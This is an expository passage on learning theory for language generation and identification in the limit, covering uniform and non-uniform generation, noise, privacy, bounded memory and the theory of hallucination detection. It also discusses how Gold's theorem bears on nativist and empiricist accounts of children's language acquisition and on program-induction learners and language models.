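For every finite class of languages, a fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to start generating. If m is the size of the largest finite intersection of languages in the class, then after m + 1 different examples, the languages that contain them all must share infinitely many strings, and the learner can generate from their intersection. Li, Raman and Tewari call this *uniform* generation, because the number of examples depends only on the class. The closure of a sample is the set of strings shared by every language in the class that contains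 the sample. They showed that an infinite class allows uniform generation exactly when there is a limit on the size of samples with a finite closure.

In *non-uniform* generation, the number of examples the learner needs may depend on the target but not on the order of the text. Charikar and Pabbaraju, and independently Li, Raman and Tewari, proved that every countable class can be generated in this sense. At step t, Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner starts with the set of all strings and goes through the first t languages in order. If a language contains all the examples seen so far and shares infinitely many strings with the current set, the learner replaces the set with their intersection. Otherwise it skips that language. It then outputs an unseen string from the final set.

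Suppose the target is at position z. Some groups made up of the target and earlier languages may have a finite intersection. Once the learner has seen at least z different examples, and more than the largest of these intersections contains, it can't skip the target. From then on, its final set lies inside the target.

The learner has to know whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that membership tests cannot replace this knowledge, even for classes of two languages. Their adversary builds the two languages while the learner runs. It puts every example in both languages and every other string the learner asks about in only one of them. The learner never finds a shared string beyond the examples, so the adversary can always choose the language that lacks the learner's output.

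One can also count errors instead of examples. If a class has s languages and the text never repeats a string, the following rule makes at most log₂ s errors:

1. The learner gives every language a weight of 1, and drops those that lack the first example.
2. It outputs an unseen string for which the languages that contain it have the greatest total weight.
3. When the next example arrives, it drops every language that lacks it, and doubles the weight of every language that contains the example but not the learner's last output. It then returns to step 2.

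The total weight never increases. The learner could have output the new example instead, so the languages that contain only its actual output weigh at least as much as those that contain only the example. Dropping the first group therefore makes up for doubling the second. Each error doubles the target's weight, which can never exceed the total of at most s. With 1,000 languages, the learner makes at most nine errors. No learner can guarantee fewer than log₂ s errors on a class arranged like a binary tree, where each example halves the candidates and the adversary always chooses the half that lacks the learner's last output.

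Finding the string with the greatest weight can take a long time. For a fixed number of finite automata, a program can do it in polynomial time by following all of them at once, but the exponent grows with the number of automata. Forbidding repetitions affects the error count but, as *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes, not which classes allow generation.

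### Two classes that cannot be combined

Merging two countable classes gives another countable class, so generation remains possible. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* shows that this can fail if even one of them is uncountable. The following pair of classes has this property:

- Each language in the first class consists of every whole number from some point up, plus finitely many other integers.
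- Each language in the second class consists of all the negative integers, plus any set of positive ones.

A learner can generate from the first class by outputting larger and larger positive numbers, and from the second by outputting unseen negative numbers. For the merged class, the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner outputs an unseen positive number, which it must eventually do because the target might be in the first class. The adversary never lists that number. It shows −1, then keeps listing positive numbers until the learner outputs another unseen one. It leaves out that number too, shows −2, and continues in the same way. The finished text lists a language in the second class, and the learner has made infinitely many errors.

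Two generators that each work for one class of languages can't always be combined into one that works for both, although in ordinary classification the union of two learnable classes is always learnable. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives an exact condition for when generation is possible, including for uncountable classes, and shows that a learner loses nothing by ignoring the order and repetition of its examples.

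### Wrong examples, privacy and limited memory

A single wrong example can make identification impossible, but generation tolerates any finite number. Charikar and Pabbaraju's method can handle them if it is changed so that, after n different examples, it accepts the i-th language when that language lacks at most n/2ⁱ⁺¹ of those examples. The target lacks only the wrong examples, so it eventually passes this test. Together, the accepted languages lack at most half of the examples, so at least half of the examples are in all of them. As n grows, this shared part becomes larger than any of the finite intersections that could make the learner skip the target. Coverage is more sensitive to wrong examples than generation is, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* reports that Bai and colleagues found strong limits on it even with finitely many.

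Privacy has a similar effect. *Differential privacy* requires that replacing any one example change the probability of any set of output sequences by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues study both tasks under this restriction. Identification can then fail even on a class of two languages, such as "all positive whole numbers except 1" and "all except 2". The text 2, 3, 4, 5, … for the first language differs in one example from the text 1, 3, 4, 5, … for the second. If a private learner is certain to settle on the first language when given the first text, it must also settle on that language with probability at least e^(−ε) when given the second text, and it would then be wrong.

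Generation from these two languages is easy because both contain every number from 3 up. More generally, if texts do not repeat strings, a learner can make the error-tolerant method private by adding random noise to its counts of missing examples. Replacing one example changes each count by at most one, while the number of missing examples that the method tolerates keeps growing. The learner must check the counts at increasingly long intervals to limit the total loss of privacy. It must also choose its outputs at random from a large range, because always avoiding exactly the examples it had seen would reveal them.

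Limited memory makes it harder to identify languages. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a class of three languages that no learner can identify if it remembers only the last language it named. The sets "all positive whole numbers except 1", "except 2" and "except 3" illustrate how this can happen. No set contains another, so the learner has to name the exact target.

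Suppose the learner's first guess is "except 1". The examples 2 and 3 must not change this guess. If one of them did, the adversary could take "except 1" as the target and repeat that example whenever the learner guesses "except 1". The learner therefore makes the same guesses on 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, … as on 3, 1, 4, 5, 6, …, although the first sequence is a text for "except 3" and the second is a text for "except 2".

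*GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results on generation, connects the memory paper's example of three languages to a different problem, in which the adversary can put the learner's own earlier outputs back into the text. In this setting, every deterministic learner that has to name languages fails on those three, even with unlimited memory.

### Detecting hallucinations

A learner might check the output of an existing language model instead of generating its own. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat the target as the set of all true statements and the model as the set G of statements it can produce. The learner reads a text for the target and can test whether any statement belongs to G. From some step on, it must correctly answer whether G contains anything outside the target.

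Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a countable class exactly when the class is identifiable. If a learner can identify the target, the detector checks at step t whether any of the first t statements is in G but not in the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector eventually finds any false statement in G.

For the converse, suppose a detector exists. A learner can run it on every language on the list, treating each language as a model's output. The learner guesses the first language that contains all the examples and that the detector currently labels free of hallucinations. The detector eventually rules out the earlier languages that properly contain the target, and the examples rule out the other wrong ones.

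In one of the paper's examples, Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say that no detector exists for the class of sets of multiples. Each set of multiples has a tell-tale, its smallest member, so the class is identifiable and their own theorem provides a detector. The detector can take the greatest common divisor of the examples as its guess and look for numbers in G that are not multiples of it.

Detection is possible for every countable class if the detector gets an informant instead of a text. The detector outputs "no hallucinations" until the informant labels a statement in G as false, which eventually happens if G contains a false statement. This method doesn't use the list of candidate languages, but it does need every false statement to be labeled eventually. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many such labels a detector would need in practice.

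### How the model differs from real language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that generation doesn't fundamentally depend on how often words and phrases occur together, since it is possible even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. Real language models rely heavily on such regularities, and they see no reason for models to stop using them. They don't offer their algorithm as an account of how real models work.

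Karbasi and colleagues list other simplifications in their model: every statement is clearly true or false, the training data contain no errors, there are no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power. They argue that these assumptions make the task easier, so a negative result suggests detection is even harder in reality. The learner gets no feedback on its answers, as in the early training of real models. Karbasi and colleagues, like Kalavasis and colleagues, see the benefit of negative examples as theoretical support for later training with human feedback.

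The requirements are also much stricter than those in practice, which weakens the inference from the negative results. A detector fails in this setting if it can't determine whether a language model would ever produce a single false statement among infinitely many. Users usually want to know how often a language model is wrong on the questions people ask, which they can estimate by checking a random sample of answers. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker task, in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a given threshold.

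## What the theorems show about how children learn language

Gold's theorem soon became part of an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, following Noam Chomsky, hold that children have innate knowledge that is specific to language. Empiricists hold that children learn language with the same general abilities they use to learn anything else. The nativist argument from the theorem, adapted from a reconstruction by Johnson, runs as follows:

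1. Children hear almost only grammatical sentences, and nobody reliably tells them which sentences are ungrammatical.
2. If nothing limits the grammars that children can consider, the possible languages form a class that no learner can identify from such data.
3. Children do learn their languages.
4. Something must therefore limit the grammars they consider. Children need it too early, and it is too complicated, for them to have learned it, so it must be innate knowledge of grammar.

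Linguists call this a *poverty of the stimulus* argument, because its premise is that children's evidence is too poor to explain what they come to know.

Gold was more cautious. In his 1967 article he suggested three ways to reconcile the theorem with the fact that children learn to speak. The first, and the only one that leads towards the idea that grammar is innate, is that the class of possible human languages may be much smaller than the standard families of grammars. The second is that children may get negative evidence that observers don't recognize as correction. The third is that the texts children hear may be restricted in some way, for example in the order of the sentences.

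### How parents respond to errors

The first premise rests largely on a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who examined how parents responded to three young children. Parents' approval depended on what the child meant, not on whether the sentence was grammatical. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives an example in which a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and the adult answers "That's right."

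Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mother-child pairs, ten from each of four age groups between two and five. They too found that explicit approval did not depend on grammar. But the mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones. A repetition is therefore a weak sign that the sentence was ungrammatical, although the study did not establish whether children can use it.

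Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, found a more informative kind of response. They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults often checked what a child meant by reformulating it in the conventional form. They reformulated errors more often than they repeated error-free sentences, and did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. The child's version and the adult's have the same meaning but different wording, so the child can infer that there was an error and where it was. The children sometimes repeated the corrected words in their next turn, and they rejected reformulations when the adult had misunderstood them.

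Such responses could in principle be enough that Gold's theorem no longer applies, because a child who tries out sentences and always finds out which ones are wrong in effect has an informant. The dispute is therefore about how reliable the responses are and whether children treat them as corrections.

Suppose parents repeat 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. If a child starts out thinking a sentence is equally likely to be grammatical or ungrammatical, one repetition should raise the odds that it is ungrammatical to only 5 to 3. Marcus (1993) calculated in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that a child would have to say the same sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical. He added that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages. But a child who leaves out articles makes the same error in hundreds of different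 sentences. If the child can recognize them as cases of one rule, the evidence accumulates much faster than for any single sentence.

Morgan and colleagues tested whether corrections of this sort work. In transcripts of three children, they analyzed more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "dog", which need an article or a similar word in English. When a child says "See ball" and the parent answers "See the ball", the researchers call the answer a *recast*. If recasts act as corrections, errors should become rarer after periods with many recasts. Instead, more recasts predicted a lower share of grammatical sentences later on, both for articles and for the position of auxiliary verbs in questions. This correlation cannot show that recasts do harm, but it does not support the idea that they eliminate errors.

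Recasts are also hard to interpret. A parent may answer "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light", although both sentences are correct. A child who took every recast as a correction would reject correct sentences. To pick out the real corrections, the child would have to know some grammar already, or have a strong bias about which differences matter. The studies of parents refute the claim that children get no information about their errors, but they don't show that this information is enough to learn a language.

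### Two meanings of "learnable"

Johnson argues that the nativist argument fails even if its first premise is true, because "learn" means one thing in the second premise and another in the third. He calls a class *identifiable* if it meets Gold's definition, and *acquirable* if children can learn its languages in the ordinary sense.

| | Identifiable | Acquirable |
|---|---|---|
| Who must succeed | at least one possible learner | almost every normal child |
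| On what data | every text, however strange | almost every normal environment |
| By when | any finite time, with no limit | roughly between the ages of one and five |
| With what result | exactly the target | the target or something similar enough |

Being identifiable in the limit and being learnable by a child are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. A text for English, in Gold's sense, could begin with five million repetitions of "yes". A child could not learn English from that text in time, but children don't have to learn from such texts. Conversely, a learner that identifies a class in the limit might take longer than a human lifetime.

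Gold's theorem is about whether languages can be identified, so it supports the second premise only if "learn" means "identify". Nobody has shown that the third premise is true in that sense, though we know it is true if "learn" means "acquire". Johnson compares this with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth. This doesn't trouble people who make calculators, because the problem cases don't come up in ordinary use.

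Children may also never converge on one exact, stable grammar in Gold's sense. Buttery (2018) observes in the lecture notes *Formal Models of Language* that languages change, and that some linguists find that even adults from similar backgrounds differ in which sentences they judge grammatical.

Johnson rejects some objections to the theorem. Some psychologists and philosophers dismissed it, saying that Gold's learner has no biases or has to test every possible grammar. But the theorem covers all learners, including biased and forgetful ones. Chomsky objected to related work because it treats a language as a set of sentences and ignores their structure. Johnson replies that the examples can include structure. One grammar may build *aaaa* as [[aa]aa] and another as [a[aa]a]. If the brackets are part of each example, these are different strings, and the theorem applies to sets of bracketed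 strings as it does to any others.

### Sentences that never turn up

The second premise also depends on what "such data" means. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what adults will say and treat failed predictions as negative evidence. Ramscar and colleagues (2013) argue that children learn from not hearing what they expect. Both proposals rely on indirect negative evidence, such as never hearing "goed".

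Johnson replies to Prinz that Gold's theorem also applies to such learners. This is correct for arbitrary texts, in which any word may first appear very late. But parents don't arrange their speech to mislead their children. The results of Horning, Angluin, and Chater and Vitányi show that positive examples can be enough if sentences come at random from distributions the learner knows something about.

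Johnson separates the theorem from what linguists call the *logical problem of language acquisition*, which is how a child recovers from a grammar that is too permissive. A child might think that English allows "Kicked Mary the boy" as well as the usual word order. No English sentence will contradict this, but the child may notice that nobody talks that way. This indirect evidence can solve the logical problem in practice, but it cannot help a learner against Gold's adversary.

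The reply that appeals to random data requires a child to have some idea of how often a missing sentence should have occurred. This is also an assumption the child brings to the task, but it is about frequencies and need not be knowledge of grammar.

### How little the theorem requires

The theorems do imply some restriction on any learner, whether an empiricist or a nativist proposes it. The languages that a learner can identify on every text form a learnable class, so they cannot include all the regular languages.

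However, a very weak restriction is enough. Suppose only that no child can store a grammar longer than a million bits. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 such grammars, so they define a finite class of languages. Every finite class has finite thickness and is therefore identifiable from text. This limit is presumably innate, since it comes from the size of the brain, but it has nothing to do with nouns, verbs or any other part of grammar.

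This limit doesn't explain how children learn, because the tell-tale sets could contain far more sentences than a child will ever hear. It shows only that a slight restriction is enough to get around Gold's theorem. To establish that grammar is innate, nativists need further evidence about what kind of restriction children have. Empiricists who have avoided the theorem still have to explain how children learn so quickly. Johnson notes that Gold's model doesn't include innateness, so the theorem cannot establish where a restriction comes from.

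A preference for simple grammars ranks the candidates without excluding any, unlike a limit on which grammars are candidates. Such a preference cannot make an unlearnable class learnable from arbitrary texts, but Horning showed that it can when the data are random. The preference need not be specific to language.

### A learner that looks for short programs

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a learner with this kind of preference. Its hypotheses are computer programs that generate strings at random. The programs combine a small set of operations, such as joining two strings, checking whether a string is empty, flipping a coin and calling another program. Together these operations can express any computation. Given a sample, the learner searches for programs that are short and make the sample probable.

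One program adds an *a*, then stops with probability 1/3 and otherwise repeats. It generates *a* with probability 1/3, *aa* with probability 2/9, *aaa* with probability 4/27, and so on for strings of any length. A program for just *a*, *aa* and *aaa* has to list them, so it is longer. Suppose the learner at first considers the shorter program a thousand times as probable. If the target is the finite language and its three strings are equally common, every three examples, one of each string, favor the longer program by 27 to 8, or about 3.4 to 1. After about 17 examples the two programs are roughly equally probable, and after that the learner increasingly favors the longer one, which is correct.

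Yang and Piantadosi gave their learner positive examples from 74 formal languages, in samples of one to 100,000 strings. They report that it succeeded in almost all cases. The learner needed fewer than ten strings for many of the languages. Infinite languages were easier to learn than small finite ones, because a rule that repeats without end has a shorter description than a list.

| Language | Result |
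|---|---|
| some number of *a*'s, then as many *b*'s, then as many *c*'s | almost perfect after about 10 strings |
| a small English grammar, with parts of speech in place of words | close approximation after a few hundred strings |
| English auxiliary verbs, such as "could have been" | approximation only |
| strings of 2, 4, 8, 16, … *a*'s | approximation only, even with large samples |
| equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in any order | difficulty learning it |

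The first of these languages is not context-free, while a finite-state machine is enough for the auxiliary verbs. For this learner, the length of the shortest program matters rather than the language's position on Gold's scale.

Yang and Piantadosi argue that a learner with infinitely many hypotheses can have less built in than a learner with only a few. They illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, but describing one particular book usually takes about as much text as the book itself. In the same way, "all programs made from these operations" may be a shorter specification than the details of a universal grammar.

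Kodner, Caplan and Yang (2022), in *Another model not for the learning of language*, object that the tests were too easy. They say the learner was tested on its training data, and its score depended on only the 25 most probable strings. A grammar could get full marks while being wrong about almost all other sentences. They show that a *trigram* model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, also does well on several of the languages by the same measure, although it is known to be inadequate for human language.

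Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, answer that those languages are simple enough for a trigram model to learn, and that the same measure gives the trigram model low scores on more complex languages. The original results also include a learner that only memorizes its sample. On the first language in the table, this learner needed about 100,000 strings to do as well as the program learner did with ten. The test must therefore have included strings that the small samples lacked, so the program learner did generalize. But the objection about the 25 strings still matters for any comparison with Gold's model, which requires a learner to get the entire language right.

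Critics also complained that the learner acquires strings and not structures. In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022), Piantadosi and Yang respond that a learner could not generalize as theirs does without finding the structure behind the strings. For example, their program for *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on puts each new pair of letters around the previous ones, as a grammar would. This is a good answer for that language, but two programs can generate the same common strings with different structures, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

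The learner does not simulate a child. Its search took up to seven days for some languages, and the strings had no meanings. Yang and Piantadosi claim only to describe the problem that children solve, not how they solve it. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (2026) brings the approach closer to real children by using a similar set of general operations to work out which program most probably produced each child's answers in a pattern task.

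### Language models

Language models are a much larger test of what a learner can get from text. Piantadosi describes a model, now several generations old, that produced sentences with several embedded clauses and made few apparent errors in agreement or pronoun use. Nobody had given it a grammar of English. This is strong evidence that a learner can learn to produce grammatical sentences without innate knowledge of grammar.

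Language models' success at learning from text does not contradict Gold's theorem, because a model doesn't have to name the exact set of grammatical sentences, and nobody arranges its training text to make it fail. Charikar and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction, contrasting Gold's negative results with the finding that generation in the limit is possible for every countable class of infinite languages. They still describe a child's evidence much as Gold did, as many valid sentences with little correction.

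Language models show that grammar can be learned without built-in knowledge of it, but not that children learn it that way from far fewer sentences. Pearl (2026) lists what any theory of language acquisition has to specify: the input, the hypotheses the child can consider, the time available, how the child updates its hypotheses, and the knowledge it ends up with. A language model differs from a child on most of these points. It trains on vastly more text than the few million sentences in the estimate that Johnson cites, and it cannot see what the speakers are talking about.

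### The nativist case without Gold's theorem

Nativists can argue from the small amount of language children hear instead of from Gold's theorem. Two children in the same town hear different sentences, yet they come to agree about many sentences that neither has heard. Kodner and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's finding that speakers acquire highly uniform grammars. A theory of learning has to explain why children generalize in the same way even where their evidence would allow them to differ.

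After the program learner saw 200 strings from the small English grammar, its leading programs agreed on many strings but disagreed on rarer ones, sometimes even when the programs were almost equally probable. Kodner and colleagues take this as a sign that it does not learn as children do. More data would remove some of the disagreement, but children also have to learn from a limited amount of data.

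A shared preference for simplicity could make children agree, but only if they all measure simplicity in the same way. What counts as simple depends on the available operations. Yang and Piantadosi included one that inserts a string into the middle of another, which makes it easy to express links between distant words. They also suggest that an operation for scrambling symbols might have helped with the language of equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. A nativist can say that choosing the right operations is what innate knowledge of grammar does. A comparison of two learners on the English auxiliary system also favours the nativist. A learner restricted to 1-reversible languages worked out the system from half of its possible sequences, while the program learner, with far fewer restrictions, could only approximate it.

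Empiricists can accept that children share a bias and still deny that it is specific to language. Most of the operations in the program learner come from models of how people learn numbers, rules and other concepts. If children use the same operations to learn patterns outside language, the bias that makes their grammars alike is general. Evidence that they generalize about sentences in ways they never do elsewhere would support nativism much more strongly than Gold's theorem does.
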